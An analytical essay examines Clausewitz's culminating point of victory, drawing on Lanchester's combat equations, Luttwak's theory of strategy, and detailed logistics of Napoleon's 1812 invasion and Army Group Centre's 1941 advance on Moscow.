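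Suppose an attacker has become too weak to advance, and his enemy is too weak to counterattack. By NATO's general definition, the attacker has culminated because he cannot continue his operation. By the US Army's 1986 definitions, he would also have culminated if the two sides were equally strong. For Clausewitz, the attacker has not gone too far, because he still has enough force to defend what he holds against this enemy and may keep it until peace.

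A commander who heard only that his attack had culminated would not know whether the enemy could attack him. If the enemy can't, the commander can stay where he is and use the ground he has taken to bargain. If the enemy is gathering fresh troops out of sight, he may need to start withdrawing while the road is still open.

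## Why going past the point brings a reversal

Clausewitz thinks history shows that the danger of a reverse is often greatest just as an attack gives way to a defence. This contradicts the reasoning that, if defence is the stronger form of war, an invader too weak to go on should be safe as soon as he stops. He raises this objection in chapter 5 and answers it in the essay on the culminating point of victory.

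Clausewitz argues that a halted invader has to defend without most of the advantages that make defence strong. He lists four: the use of the ground, a prepared theatre of war, the support of the people, and the benefit of waiting while the enemy has to act. An exhausted invader usually halts at the tip of a triangle that points deep into enemy country. Clausewitz says the invader can still make full use of the ground, but he generally has no prepared theatre, the people are against him, and he gains much less from waiting.

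### The four advantages on conquered land

Even the ground may help an invader less than Clausewitz allows in the essay. A hill protects whoever holds it, but an exhausted invader halts where his strength runs out, and the best hill may be 20 km behind him. He can use it only by giving up the land in between.

The claim about the prepared theatre depends on how long the invader has been there. He has no fortifications on the day he halts, but he can build them if the enemy gives him time. The German attack in the west stalled in 1914, yet German troops still held trenches in large parts of northern France and Belgium in 1917, when a French offensive failed to break through. They had held conquered land from prepared positions for more than three years when they left their trenches to attack in the spring of 1918. According to the Claremont Review of Books, discussing David Stevenson's history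 *With Our Backs to the Wall* (2011), they gained ground at first but lost men in the open faster than Germany could replace them. After several months the survivors were badly placed for defence, and the Allies counterattacked and drove them back towards Germany. Clausewitz's premise is therefore strongest for the first weeks after a halt.

The people do not always turn against an invader. Clausewitz concedes in chapter 2 that they sometimes prefer the invader to their own army, and in Book VIII he says that in the wars of the mid-eighteenth century they took part only as a "blind instrument". IRSEM's *How do wars end?*, from the French defence ministry's research institute, says that until 1807 rulers were ready to negotiate with Napoleon after a major defeat, but that from then on peoples under French occupation refused to accept the result of the battle and fought on. Clausewitz's premise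 that the people turn against an invader fits the wars after 1807 better than the earlier ones.

Waiting helps a defender when his enemy hesitates to attack. Clausewitz argues that an invasion tends to end this hesitation, because it damages the enemy's interests and rouses him to act. His example is the Austrian commander Daun, who left Frederick the Great undisturbed in Silesia and Saxony but would never have done so in Bohemia. The example partly undermines his point, because Silesia and Saxony were also conquests, and Frederick had taken Silesia from Austria. An enemy may tolerate an invader in one province and not in another, depending on how much he values the province and perhaps on how long ago he lost it.

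Even if all these premises are true, they show only that a halted invader defends less well than an army at home. The invader's defence might still be stronger than his attack. Clausewitz recognises this, saying that the loss of these advantages explains why the gap between defence and attack narrows, but that he needs a further argument to show how it can close or briefly reverse.

### Why armies don't stop in time

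Clausewitz draws a further argument from mechanics. A force that could stop a moving body gradually will fail if it has too little time to act. He thinks something similar happens in the mind of a commander who has set himself on a goal. The reasons for stopping take time to affect him fully, and his army may pass the culminating point before he notices. The confidence that comes with attacking can also carry exhausted troops forward. Clausewitz compares them to a horse pulling a load uphill, which finds it easier to go on than to stop.

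The comparison fits the army's situation as well as the commander's state of mind. A horse that stops on a slope has to hold the load still and then start it moving again. An invader who halts has to dig in, feed his men from one district instead of marching on to fresh ones, and prepare for an enemy who may stop retreating. He can put off all of this by advancing another day. A commander may therefore go too far because the difficulties of halting are immediate, while some of the difficulties of advancing come later.

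Success makes it even harder to stop. In *Strategy*, a talk about his book of the same name, the military strategist and historian Edward Luttwak (2002) says that victory excites a leader and that everyone around him applauds. Luttwak thinks it takes cold calculation to halt at the moment when going on is easiest.

Neither writer shows that momentum explains most cases of going too far. It explains the German offensives of 1918 poorly, because the German army in the west had been mainly on the defensive beforehand. Its commanders, Hindenburg and Ludendorff, attacked because they thought they would lose by waiting. They expected American troops to give the Allies a decisive advantage in numbers, and they feared that tanks and other new methods would soon let the Allies break through. Clausewitz believed that most generals preferred to stop well short of the culminating point, so he can only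 have meant momentum to explain the mistakes of the bolder ones.

### Why the counterblow is so heavy

Clausewitz calls a step past the culminating point destructive, not merely useless, because it causes a disproportionate reaction. He thinks this is too familiar to need much explanation. The main causes, he says, are the lack of organisation in the conquered land and the violent effect of a serious loss on troops who expected another victory.

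An army beaten in enemy territory may have to retreat along the one road it came by, because it lacks the fortresses, depots and officials it would have at home. The troops guarding that road are also in danger, because a post strong enough to drive off raiders cannot stop an army. In the invented campaign of the earlier sections, the attacker had left 32,000 men in posts along 400 km of road. If the defender broke through at the front, he could attack these posts one at a time, and they would be little help to each other.

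The change in morale then increases the losses. Clausewitz expected the defenders' courage to rise, often to the point of audacity, while the attackers became deeply dejected. An army that had been winning might be thankful to lose all its gains but none of its own territory. He gave no figures for this and appealed to "all general experience". The causes he identified suggest that the counterblow should be milder when the invader has prepared positions to fall back on or withdraws before losing a battle.

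### Lanchester's square law

A simple model of combat shows another way in which a small loss of strength could have a large effect. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed it in 1914. He assumed that every soldier puts enemies out of action at a steady rate, so that each army's losses depend on how many enemies are still fighting. If the armies have A and B soldiers of equal quality, and each soldier puts k enemies out of action per minute, then:

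dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA

Multiplying the first equation by A and the second by B makes their right-hand sides equal, so A² − B² stays constant throughout the battle. If the armies fight until one has no soldiers left, the larger finishes with √(A² − B²). In the general version, given in Kirkpatrick's *How Important are Superior Numbers?* (2021), an army's fighting power is proportional to the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units.

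The table uses invented numbers to compare this square law with Lanchester's linear law, under which equally good armies lose men one for one, as in a series of duels.

| Attackers | Defenders | Left under the square law | Left under the linear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 60 attackers | 20 attackers |
| 85 | 80 | About 29 attackers | 5 attackers |
| 80 | 80 | Nobody | Nobody |
| 75 | 80 | About 28 defenders | 5 defenders |

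Suppose sickness and guard duty reduce the attackers from 100 men to 75, while the defenders have 80. Under the square law, 100 attackers would win with 60 survivors, but 75 would be wiped out, leaving 28 defenders. Most of this change happens near equal numbers, where a drop from 85 attackers to 75 reverses the result.

The same thing happens in the invented campaign. If the armies fought to the end after 300 km, the attacker would win with about 62,000 men left, but after 400 km the defender would win with about 43,000.

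A modest difference in effectiveness can make up for a small difference in numbers. For 75 men to match 80, each has to be about 1.14 times as effective, since (80/75)² is roughly 1.14. An invader might have that advantage on good ground but lack it in a hastily chosen camp. When numbers are nearly equal, the advantages Clausewitz lists could therefore decide the battle.

The square law assumes that every soldier can reach the enemy and turns to a new target when one falls. It also assumes that the soldiers on each side are alike and stay equally effective throughout the battle, that no reinforcements arrive, and that nobody runs away. Real armies usually break off long before one side is wiped out.

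The law has fitted historical battles poorly. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) mentions an early success, in which Engel found a reasonable match between the calculated and actual American casualties on Iwo Jima in 1945. Later studies gave the law less support. Hartley and Helmbold (1995) tested it on the Inchon–Seoul campaign of 1950 and found that it did not fit the data when they treated the campaign as a single battle with constant effectiveness. The law fitted when they divided the campaign into three battles, with a new one every six or seven days, but a model with constant casualties fitted just as well.

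*Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that the square law, the linear law and a logarithmic law fit the two battles about equally well, and that none fit them particularly well. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts that paper among nine tests, none of which could establish the square law. All nine used data that the institute had compiled, so an error in its records could have affected more than one of them.

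Some of the trouble may come from counting troops who were not in action. Kirkpatrick studied battles of the American Civil War and counted only the troops effectively engaged. A side with twice as many in action tended to suffer half the enemy's losses, which is the ratio the square law predicts (Johnson, 1990, *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice*). Kirkpatrick concludes that an army's size matters less than its ability to get its units into action. His result supports Clausewitz's practice of comparing the forces at the front, but not predictions based on the size of whole armies.

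Lanchester's square law can illustrate how a small loss near parity might decide a battle, but it is weak evidence that real reversals are so abrupt. Under the linear law, the same loss would still turn victory into defeat, but the number of survivors would change far less. Clausewitz bases his argument on retreat and morale, which both laws leave out.

### Attacks that win before the point

An attacker whose superiority is shrinking should still go on if his enemy will give in before that superiority runs out. Napoleon's attack on Prussia in 1806 is an example. After the French defeated the Prussians at Jena and Auerstedt on 14 October, Napoleon pursued them. His troops were in Berlin before the end of the month, and several strong fortresses surrendered with little resistance. If he had halted to spare his own men, he would have given the beaten army time to recover and its Russian ally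 time to arrive.

Even so, the pursuit did not end the war. The Prussian king fled east and fought on beside the Russians. In February 1807 Napoleon fought them at Eylau, where both sides lost heavily and neither won clearly. He made peace in July, after defeating the Russians at Friedland, and Prussia lost about half its territory. Napoleon kept his superiority long enough to win, but he had to keep it for nine months and overcome the resistance of a second country.

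In the invented campaign, the attacker still has about 13,700 more men than the defender after advancing 300 km. If the enemy's capital is another 40 km away and its fall will bring peace, he can reach it with about 5,500 more men than the defender. If it is another 100 km away, he will arrive with the smaller army.

A commander seldom knows that taking a city will end the war, so he also has to consider what happens if it doesn't. Suppose he values a safe halt at 40, complete victory at 100 and a reversal at −60. Going on is then worth it only if his chance of victory is above 62.5%. The worse a reversal would be, the higher that chance needs to be. If he values a reversal at −200 instead, it must be above 80%.

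The National Interest's *Why Empires Rise and Fall, According to One Great Military Expert* points out that some commanders may pass the culminating point and still find a way to win, while cautious ones may fail with plenty of food and ammunition left.

Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, but Prussia joined the coalition against him in 1813 and helped drive him from power the following year. His treatment of the country after its defeat had helped make it an enemy, which raises the question of whether all success in war creates enemies.

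### Luttwak's general claim

Luttwak thinks that going past the culminating point brings a reversal unless the victor stops in time. In *Strategy*, a pair of lectures at Yale (Luttwak 1989), he credits Clausewitz with the idea at the centre of his own theory, that every action in a conflict turns into its opposite after passing a culminating point. Clausewitz had applied the idea to campaigns, and Luttwak extends it to weapons, alliances and relations between states at peace. The Nation's *Shelf Life* quotes him saying that the logic of strategy holds for "every culture in every age".

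In Luttwak's theory, the reversal comes mostly from other people's reactions. In the 2002 talk, he says that a leader who keeps repeating what has won him victories will "unfailingly reach a culminating point of success" and then collapse. Neutral countries begin to fear him and turn against him, and the enemies he has beaten find allies. Luttwak contrasts this with business, where opening one more restaurant would not weaken a hamburger chain that already has 2,730.

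New weapons provoke reactions as well. Hood (2020), reviewing Luttwak's book in *The Logic of War and Peace*, explains that an effective weapon encourages the enemy to develop a countermeasure, so less remarkable equipment may stay useful for longer. Luttwak's example in the Yale lectures is nuclear weapons. By the late 1950s, the United States had equipped and trained its forces so heavily for nuclear war that its air force was losing the ability to fight any other kind. Thirty years later, most of its forces were again preparing mainly for non-nuclear war. However, the number of nuclear weapons had grown in the meantime and nobody had found a way to defeat them, so the example shows a change in military planning more than a reversal of success.

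In a 2011 article (archived by Military Strategy Magazine, 2019), Luttwak argued that China's growing strength could make it weaker by uniting other countries against it. He thought a conciliatory policy could reduce this effect. Between 1960 and 1965, China settled its borders with five neighbours by conceding at least 60% of the disputed land in each case. By his account, China pressed its claims harder from 2008, and India, Japan and Vietnam improved their relations with the United States. This is evidence of a reaction, but such a reaction may not be strong enough to weaken the rising state.

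Many conquests have lasted. Rome held Gaul for about five centuries. The English crown conquered Wales in the thirteenth century, and Wales is still part of the United Kingdom. Frederick the Great kept most of Silesia despite Austria's attempts to recover it, and Germany held most of the province until 1945. It is hard to blame that loss on the resistance Frederick had aroused two hundred years earlier. No empire lasts for ever, so Luttwak's prediction of a reversal is bound to come true if any loss at any later date counts as one.

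Luttwak allows for exceptions. In a passage from his book reproduced in Warbird Forum's *The paradoxical logic of strategy*, he says that a course of action will tend to turn into its opposite unless "some exogenous change" in the participants' circumstances outweighs the logic. According to a review in the Claremont Review of Books, his book on China also describes a culminating point of resistance, beyond which a rising state is so strong that its neighbours submit instead of uniting against it.

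Each of these exceptions is plausible, but together they could explain away almost any case that contradicts the theory. If a conquest lasts, Luttwak can say that the neighbours submitted, that the victor was conciliatory, or that something outside the conflict changed. The same reviewer argues that the culminating point is not fixed, since skilful leaders can extend their power a long way without provoking a decisive reaction, and that stopping too soon is also risky.

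Steven Postrel, who taught business strategy, makes a different objection in Reason's *The Paradoxes of War*. Luttwak describes a general who can attack along a good road or a bad one. The defender expects him on the good road and blocks it, so the bad road becomes the better choice. But the defender can foresee this too, so the reasoning seems endless. Postrel replies that in game theory it can end in an equilibrium, where neither general would gain by changing his plan even if he knew the other's.

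Suppose an unblocked attack is worth 10 to the attacker on the good road and 6 on the bad one, and a blocked attack is worth nothing. The attacker's best plan is to choose at random, taking the good road three times in eight. The defender's best plan is to block the good road five times in eight and the bad road otherwise. The attacker gains 3.75 on average, whichever road he takes. Neither side can do better by changing its plan, so there is no further reversal. Similarly, a growing state and its rivals might reach a balance in which the state stops gaining but keeps what it has.

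To test Luttwak's claim, a historian would have to decide in advance how soon a reversal must come, perhaps within thirty years, and choose a list of conquering states without regard to what happened to them later. The historian would also have to judge, before looking at the outcomes, which states had been conciliatory and which neighbours were likely to submit. If Luttwak is right, opposition should grow after the states' victories, and those that kept expanding should lose their gains to that opposition more often than those that stopped.

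If a state expanded without restraint, met no growing resistance and still had its conquests after thirty years, that would be evidence against the claim that success "unfailingly" provokes its own defeat. Many such states would be evidence against the weaker claim that it usually does. Clausewitz did not make even the weaker claim, since he expected a large state's small allies to desert it once it began to lose.

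## The invasions of Russia in 1812 and 1941

Clausewitz served on the Russian side during Napoleon's invasion in 1812, and his most detailed figures on how marching wears down an army concern that campaign. In 1941 a German army group took much the same route towards Moscow, supplied by lorry and rail. Historians have counted Napoleon's men and the German trains, so the two campaigns give a rough measure of how an army weakens as it advances.

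### Counting Napoleon's army

Napoleon's main force crossed the Niemen, the river on Russia's western border, on 24 June 1812. In 1869 Charles Joseph Minard, a retired French engineer, drew the campaign as a band across a map, with one millimetre of width for every 10,000 men. The band starts at 422,000 men and narrows to 100,000 at Moscow. A second band, for the retreat, ends with 10,000 men leaving Russia in December. On these figures, almost four-fifths of the shrinkage came before the retreat began.

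Minard made two simplifications that affect how readers understand the chart. According to masswerk's *Observing Minard Observing Napoléon*, he noted on the sheet that he had drawn some detached troops, under Napoleon's brother Jérôme and Marshal Davout, as if they had marched with the main army throughout. He also drew the advance and the retreat as separate paths, although they largely overlapped. This hides the fact that the army retreated through country it had already stripped of food, which was one reason for the disaster.

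Modern totals for the 1812 invasion force are mostly higher than Minard's, and they vary because historians count different troops. TASS's *1812 When Napoleon Ventured East* gives 466,500 men without the reserves and more than 647,000 with them. History of War's *Napoleon's Russian Campaign of 1812* describes a first line of over 400,000 men, a second of about 165,000 to supply reinforcements, and a third of 50,000 to 60,000 to guard the rear. Clausewitz writes of 600,000 men crossing the Niemen in Book VIII, but he starts from 301,000 in Book V, where he counts only the central force that went on towards Moscow.

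Estimates of the survivors vary for the same reason. Minard's chart ends with 10,000 men. Clausewitz mentions 50,000 who came back across the Niemen under the flank commanders Macdonald, Reynier and Schwarzenberg. History of War estimates that 93,000 men were still alive and with the army at the start of 1813.

The fall from 422,000 to 100,000 therefore includes many men who were alive but hundreds of kilometres from Moscow, although masswerk describes the 100,000 at Moscow as the men still alive. The corps on the flanks, under Macdonald, Oudinot, Saint-Cyr, Reynier and Schwarzenberg, had about 145,000 men at the outset by History of War's figures, or a third of the first line. The remaining corps had 298,500, close to the 301,000 in Book V.

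### What wore down the central army

When the central army reached Smolensk in mid-August, 52 days after the crossing, it had 182,000 men. Clausewitz divides the missing men as follows.

| Cause | Men | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Detachments | 13,500 | 11% |
| Battle | At most 10,000 | 8% |
| Sickness and straggling | About 95,000 | 80% |

Clausewitz estimated the battle losses himself, reasoning that there had been only two engagements worth mentioning. Even if the true number was twice his estimate, sickness and straggling would still account for more than 70% of the fall in the army's strength. Nearly a third of the army had dropped out over roughly 525 km, in summer, before it had fought a major battle.

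Clausewitz puts the army's total losses at 144,000 by the battle of Borodino, three weeks after Smolensk, and 198,000 at Moscow eight days later. That would leave about 89,500 men, after subtracting the earlier detachments. He says the Borodino figure includes the battle's casualties, but this is hard to believe, since another 54,000 men would then have disappeared in eight days without a major battle. The numbers make more sense if the count came just before the fighting, because the 54,000 would then include the French losses at Borodino, which TASS puts at about 30,000.

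Battle therefore mattered more in the second half of the advance, but it doesn't explain most of the decline. Even if the French lost as many men at Smolensk as at Borodino, which is probably an overestimate, battle would account for about 70,000 of the 198,000 men lost, or little more than a third.

Clausewitz and Minard roughly agree on the army's size at Moscow, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because both relied on the French historian Chambray. TASS offers some further support, reporting that modern researchers also put the army at no more than 100,000 when it reached Mozhaysk, just before Moscow.

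Clausewitz blamed the losses on the huge number of men using one road, the shortage of food, and an enemy who retreated without ever being routed. He pointed out that the army halted for about two weeks at Vilna and eleven days at Vitebsk, which gave it time to recover some of its stragglers. He didn't think the roads, which were mostly sand, were especially bad.

Napoleon knew that an army of this size could not live off the land in Russia, so he filled depots in Poland and Germany and formed 26 transport battalions. Each soldier was to cross the Niemen with 24 days' food, four days' in his pack and twenty in the wagons. But according to History of War, the planners expected the wagons and herds of cattle to move much faster than they did. The wagons sank into the roads, and the army was running short of food almost before it reached the river. During the retreat, the survivors came upon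 full depots whose supplies nobody had managed to move far enough east.

Regiments had to find their own food between Vilna and Vitebsk. Some soldiers brought back flour but had no bread ovens, so they stirred it into soup. The Russians made the search harder by destroying mills and food stores and driving off livestock as they withdrew. Men who left the column to look for food often did not return, and TASS says desertion and looting became common.

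Of the causes of weakening that Clausewitz lists, distance from supplies reduced the central army most, and the army's size made this problem worse. Guarding the flanks came next, though it took few men from the central column after the start, only because Napoleon had already assigned so many other corps to it. The departure of allies hardly mattered until the Prussian general Yorck made a separate agreement with the Russians, when the army was already ruined.

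The Russians also lost men rapidly once they began to pursue the French. Clausewitz says that their main army left Kaluga with 120,000 men and reached Vilna with 30,000, although few of the men it lost had fallen in combat. The defender lost three-quarters of his army marching across the same country in winter, even though he was on his own territory and had the population on his side. The Russians could sustain these losses because the French were losing men even faster.

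Most of Napoleon's men were already gone when the worst of the cold came, although cold is the most famous explanation for his defeat. Minard's chart reinforces that impression by giving temperatures only for the retreat. TASS quotes the Russian partisan leader Denis Davydov, who wrote that the temperature never fell below −17 °C between Moscow and the river Berezina. French troops had fought in harder frosts in Holland in 1795 and at Eylau in 1807, but there they had been fed. In November 1812, fresher French troops who had spent the autumn in the north remained fit to fight in the same weather. Davydov had reason to credit the Russian army with the victory, but the condition of the fresher troops supports him.

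### Moscow without a peace

By the time he reached Moscow, Napoleon had lost his superiority in numbers. TASS puts the Russian regular army facing him in June at 252,000, little more than half the size of his invasion force, not counting its reserves. At Borodino, he had about 135,000 men against 150,000 Russians, some of whom were militia. The French lost about 30,000 and the Russians 40,000 to 50,000, which left each side with something over 100,000. The Russians withdrew, and Napoleon entered Moscow on 15 September.

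Napoleon expected the Russians to offer peace once he held Moscow. Instead, fires destroyed about three-quarters of the city in four days, including much of the housing he had counted on for the winter. He waited five weeks while the Russian commander, Kutuzov, moved his army south-west of the city. From there, Kutuzov could threaten the road to Smolensk and keep the French out of the southern provinces, which had not been stripped of food.

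Clausewitz uses Moscow in Book VIII, chapter 3, to contrast two ways of judging success in war. A commander can treat his gains like points in a game, which he keeps whatever happens next. This suits a limited war for a province or a fortress. In a war to overthrow the enemy, however, Clausewitz thinks nothing is won or lost until the end. Conquering Moscow and half of Russia was worth nothing to Napoleon unless it brought him the peace he wanted. To get that peace he also had to destroy the Russian army, and he missed his chance. The territory then became worse than useless, because his army was stranded in the middle of it.

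Later in Book VIII, Clausewitz rejects the common view that Napoleon, who had considered halting at Vitebsk until 1813, went too far or too fast. He argues that Russia was too large for anyone to occupy, even with 500,000 men, and that an invader could defeat it only by breaking the will of its government and people. In his view, this required a blow that reached Moscow. If Napoleon had stopped in Lithuania, he would have faced a winter of miserable defence with no reason to expect peace at the end of it.

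Clausewitz thought that Napoleon had started the campaign too late in the year, wasted lives in his attacks, neglected his supplies and line of retreat, and stayed too long in Moscow. Without these mistakes, Napoleon might have brought home 250,000 men instead of 50,000. The campaign would still have failed, but Clausewitz would have considered it a reasonable gamble.

This makes the culminating point hard to mark on a map of 1812, because it depends on when peace will come, and Alexander, the Russian emperor, did not intend to make peace. A halt at Vitebsk or Smolensk would have left Napoleon with a stronger army and a shorter road than he had at Moscow, but he would still have had to feed and guard that army for an unknown number of months while Russia raised more troops. If Clausewitz is right that no available army could hold the country, Napoleon had passed the culminating point soon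 after he crossed the border, and only a Russian collapse could have saved him.

In defending Napoleon, Clausewitz criticises people who judge a campaign by its result. Yet he also says that the 1812 campaign could not have succeeded because the Russian government stood firm, which he knew only from the result. Alexander had made peace in 1807 after the defeat at Friedland, so Napoleon had some reason to think he would do so again.

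Napoleon left Moscow on 19 October and marched towards Kaluga. Most historians have thought he wanted to retreat by a new road through country that still had food. Clausewitz, in *The Campaign of 1812 in Russia*, disagreed, because Napoleon had no supply depots on that road and his army would have starved within a week. He thought Napoleon only meant to push Kutuzov aside before retreating the way he had come. Francis Egerton, who translated the book in 1843, replied by citing a dispatch of 24 October in which Napoleon told Marshal Victor that he expected to move his line of operation to the new road.

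Egerton's account implies that Napoleon still had a choice of roads until the battle of Maloyaroslavets, after which he turned back towards Smolensk, while Clausewitz's implies that he had lost that choice before he left Moscow. Either way, the army had to return by the road it had already stripped of supplies. At the end of November, about 19,000 men of the main force crossed the Berezina near Studenka, and Napoleon burned the bridges when some 40,000 stragglers had not yet crossed.

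### Army Group Centre in 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 with three army groups. Army Group Centre, under Field Marshal Fedor von Bock, advanced through Minsk and Smolensk towards Moscow, which is 1,070 km by rail from the border at Terespol. German planners expected to win the war in two large battles, one near the border and one around Smolensk, and had no detailed plan for supplying a third.

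Davie (2017) reconstructs the German supply plan in *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War 1941–1945*. Lorries would supply the first stage of the advance while engineers repaired the railways behind it. Trains would then fill a new supply base near Minsk, and lorries would carry supplies from there as far as Smolensk.

The long-distance lorries could carry 60,000 tonnes at a time. Davie puts their capacity at 9 million tonne-kilometres a day (tonnes multiplied by distance carried) and the needs of the three army groups at 32,000 tonnes a day. The lorries could therefore fully supply the armies up to about 280 km from the depots. At 400 km they could deliver only 22,500 tonnes a day, or 70% of what the armies needed, and at 600 km only 15,000 tonnes, less than half. These figures assume that all the lorries kept running, which they did not do for long on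 Soviet roads.

Beyond that range, the armies depended on the railways. The plan gave each of the three army groups 24 trains a day. A German military train carried about 450 tonnes, so 72 trains would bring just over 32,000 tonnes for the whole front. This covered only fuel, ammunition and some of the food, not replacement soldiers, horses and equipment. Later in the war, a single army group needed 75 trains a day in normal conditions, and more than 100 during heavy fighting.

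Soviet railways used a wider gauge than German ones, so German trains could not run on them until engineers had moved the rails closer together. By 3 July, German trains were unloading at Baranovichi, and captured Soviet rolling stock could go on to Minsk. By 31 July, supplies were arriving by rail at Orsha, and by 28 August there was a standard-gauge line to Smolensk.

The army group had taken Smolensk by then, and most of it had stopped there. Accounts differ on how many trains it was receiving. A passage quoted in *The Logistics of Barbarossa (or lack of it)*, an online discussion, gives about 14 a day in mid-July and 24 in mid-August. According to Weapons and Warfare's *1941 USSR's railway system*, Bock needed 30 a day to build up stocks for an attack on Moscow and was getting 18 at best. The table compares these figures with Davie's for the end of the year.

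| Period | Area | Trains a day wanted | Trains a day running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | Army Group Centre | 24 | About 14 |
| Mid-August | Army Group Centre | 24 | About 24 |
| Build-up for Moscow | Army Group Centre | 30 | 18 at best |
| Last four weeks of 1941 | Whole front | 100–170 | 47.5 |

The figures for August come from brief second-hand accounts, so they are less reliable than Davie's. Davie draws on post-war research by Eugen Kreidler, a German railway official who interviewed the men who had run the lines.

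The passage in *The Logistics of Barbarossa (or lack of it)* concludes from the 24 trains a day that the army group could have marched on Moscow in August at full strength. That seems too optimistic, because 24 trains a day was the bare minimum in the original plan, with nothing for replacements and little to put aside for a new offensive. Davie says that even after a pause of more than a month, the army group did not have enough supplies to reach Moscow.

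Hitler sent part of the army group's armour south to help take Kiev. The offensive against Moscow began at the start of October, paused for about two weeks in early November because of mud and shortages, and reached the outskirts of the city by early December. In the last four weeks of the year, an average of 47.5 trains a day for the entire front crossed the border. Even if all had been full military trains, they would have carried about 21,000 tonnes a day, two-thirds of the amount in the summer plan.

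The Soviets counterattacked on 5 December and drove the Germans back from Moscow. The Soviets also had shortages. Davie (2024) notes that the invaders had captured some munitions factories and that others were still on trains heading east. But the Soviet railways had brought new divisions to the front, including troops from the Far East, while the German armies were short of replacements.

The counteroffensive did not destroy Army Group Centre. *Retreat from Moscow* (Stahel, 2019) has a chapter on that winter subtitled "Army Group Centre holds". The army group gave up a good deal of ground, but it was still fighting in Belorussia in the summer of 1944.

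### Van Creveld and Davie on the railways

Historians disagree about why the Germans ran short of supplies. The best-known account is Martin van Creveld's *Supplying War* (1977). According to Davie's *A Response to 'Russia's Iron Horse and its Logistic Limitation'* (2024), van Creveld thought the difference in railway gauge was the main cause of the army's supply problems from August 1941. Davie is a critic and summarizes van Creveld in only a few lines, so the full argument may be more complex.

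Davie replies that the engineers had converted about 16,000 km of track by early August, more than 4,000 km of it behind Army Group Centre. This was enough track to support the advance, but too few trains could run on it. The engineers had orders to stay within seven days of the advancing troops, so they moved the rails, patched the bridges and went on. They left repairs to the signals, telephones and engine depots to other units, which had few staff and hardly any equipment. The railway headquarters for the central sector started work with 60 men, no telephones and no timetables.

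A steam railway needs these things because no single engine pulls a train the whole way. Each engine pulls the train about 80 km to the next depot, where another takes over, and then returns to its own depot. A line from Terespol to Moscow would have had about thirteen such stretches, and the stretch with the fewest working engines would have limited traffic on the whole line. Only one train may enter a section of track at a time, and without signals to control this, trains have to keep much further apart.

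The retreating Soviets had concentrated on wrecking the railway depots. Davie estimates that one destroyed depot put about 100 km of track out of use. German engines then had to stand in the open through the winter, and by February 1942 at least 70% of them had broken down. The Germans had also left loaded trains standing at the end of the line. Army Group Centre's transport officer did not realise until August that he would have to unload them to get his 24 trains a day.

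Evidence from further south also favours Davie. On a typical day in April 1942, 104 trains reached Kazatin in western Ukraine, 64 reached Dnepropetrovsk, and only 34 got as far as Stalino. Some trains may have been bound for places west of Stalino, but the track had reached Stalino and the armies there were still short of supplies.

Davie's evidence that track conversion kept pace with the advance is weaker for August than it looks. The standard-gauge line caught up with the army at Smolensk at the end of August partly because the army had halted there for weeks. The engineers might not have kept up if it had gone straight on to Moscow.

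The difference in gauge also contributed to the shortage of engines. The Soviets lost only about 2,000 of their 24,200 locomotives, and many of those lost were unserviceable, so the Germans could not just run Soviet trains on Soviet track. They had to bring their own engines, which needed working depots. Davie is probably right that capacity was the immediate limit, but the gauge helps explain why capacity was so hard to provide.

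The two readings put the culminating point in different places. If unconverted track was the main problem, the army group could safely advance about as far as its lorries could reach from the last converted station. That was at most 300 km from Smolensk, and Moscow was roughly 400 km away by road, so the culminating point would have been somewhat short of Moscow. It would have moved east as the engineers converted more track, so Bock could have gone further by waiting for them.

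If Davie is right, waiting at Smolensk did much less good. The trains brought little more each day than the army used, so stocks grew slowly even when it was not attacking. The full army group may already have been near its limit in August, at least for a long offensive, although a smaller force could have gone further on the same number of trains. Once the engines began to freeze, the limit moved back towards the border while the troops were still advancing. Waiting would have helped only if the Germans had used the time to repair depots and signals.

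Neither reading locates the culminating point exactly, because supply alone does not show whether an army can hold its ground. In December 1941, Army Group Centre could not hold the outskirts of Moscow, but it did hold a line further west with fewer trains than anyone had thought necessary. It had therefore passed the culminating point by the time the Soviets attacked.

### How far the two cases are alike

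Both invaders planned for a short war. Napoleon hoped to win a decisive battle in western Russia within about twenty days. The Germans thought two battles would be enough. When the defenders did not give in, both invaders went on towards Moscow with supply systems designed for a shorter advance. By the time they arrived, the defenders had raised new troops faster than the invaders could replace their losses.

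Different shortages weakened the two armies. Napoleon's men were short of food from the first weeks and dropped out on the march, most of them before Borodino. The German infantry in 1941 could find much of its food locally, as Clausewitz would have expected, but not shells, petrol or spare parts. It depended on trains for these, and a wrecked depot or a frozen boiler could stop a train hundreds of kilometres behind the front.

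The reversals also differed in scale. Napoleon's central army practically ceased to exist, while Army Group Centre survived. One likely reason is that the Germans fell back towards their own railway stations, which shortened their supply lines. Napoleon's men also had full depots behind them, but they had to walk for weeks through stripped country to reach them.

The same general mechanism operated in both campaigns, but through different causes. It is hard to tell which army weakened faster, because the figures for 1812 are numbers of men and those for 1941 are numbers of trains.

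The invasions of 1812 and 1941 are poor evidence of how often a deep advance ends in a reversal, because they are famous for having failed. Both also took place in a very large country whose government refused to make peace. A fairer sample would include campaigns such as the offensive from the Vistula to the Oder in January 1945, in which Soviet forces advanced about 550 km and held the ground they took.

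The Soviets had learned to set a limit for each offensive in advance. Davie says that a typical one lasted about ten days and covered 150 km, or 300 km for a tank army. The troops carried their supplies, then stopped and waited for the railway. In January 1945 they went much further than planned, because they captured food depots and a working railway, including its trains, beyond the Vistula. That railway brought one tank army 300 tonnes of fuel a day, at least 85% of what the army used. Engineers also opened a new railway bridge over the Vistula on the ninth day of the offensive, although the work should have taken twenty days.

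Even so, the Soviets had supply problems too. By the time they reached the Oder, lorries could barely supply the leading units, and ammunition ran short as soon as serious fighting began. They were then about 70 km from Berlin but did not launch their final attack on the city until April. Unlike the Russians facing Napoleon in 1812, the Germans had too few troops left to take advantage of how far the attackers had advanced.

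## Judging the point in advance

A commander who wants to stop in time has to estimate where the culminating point lies before he reaches it. At the end of *On the Culminating Point of Victory*, Clausewitz lists what he would need to know, and most of it concerns how other people will react. The enemy's army may harden after the first blow, or slight damage may be enough to shatter it. The enemy may collapse in shock or turn on the attacker like a wounded bull. Other states may be frightened or may take up arms, and alliances may dissolve or form.

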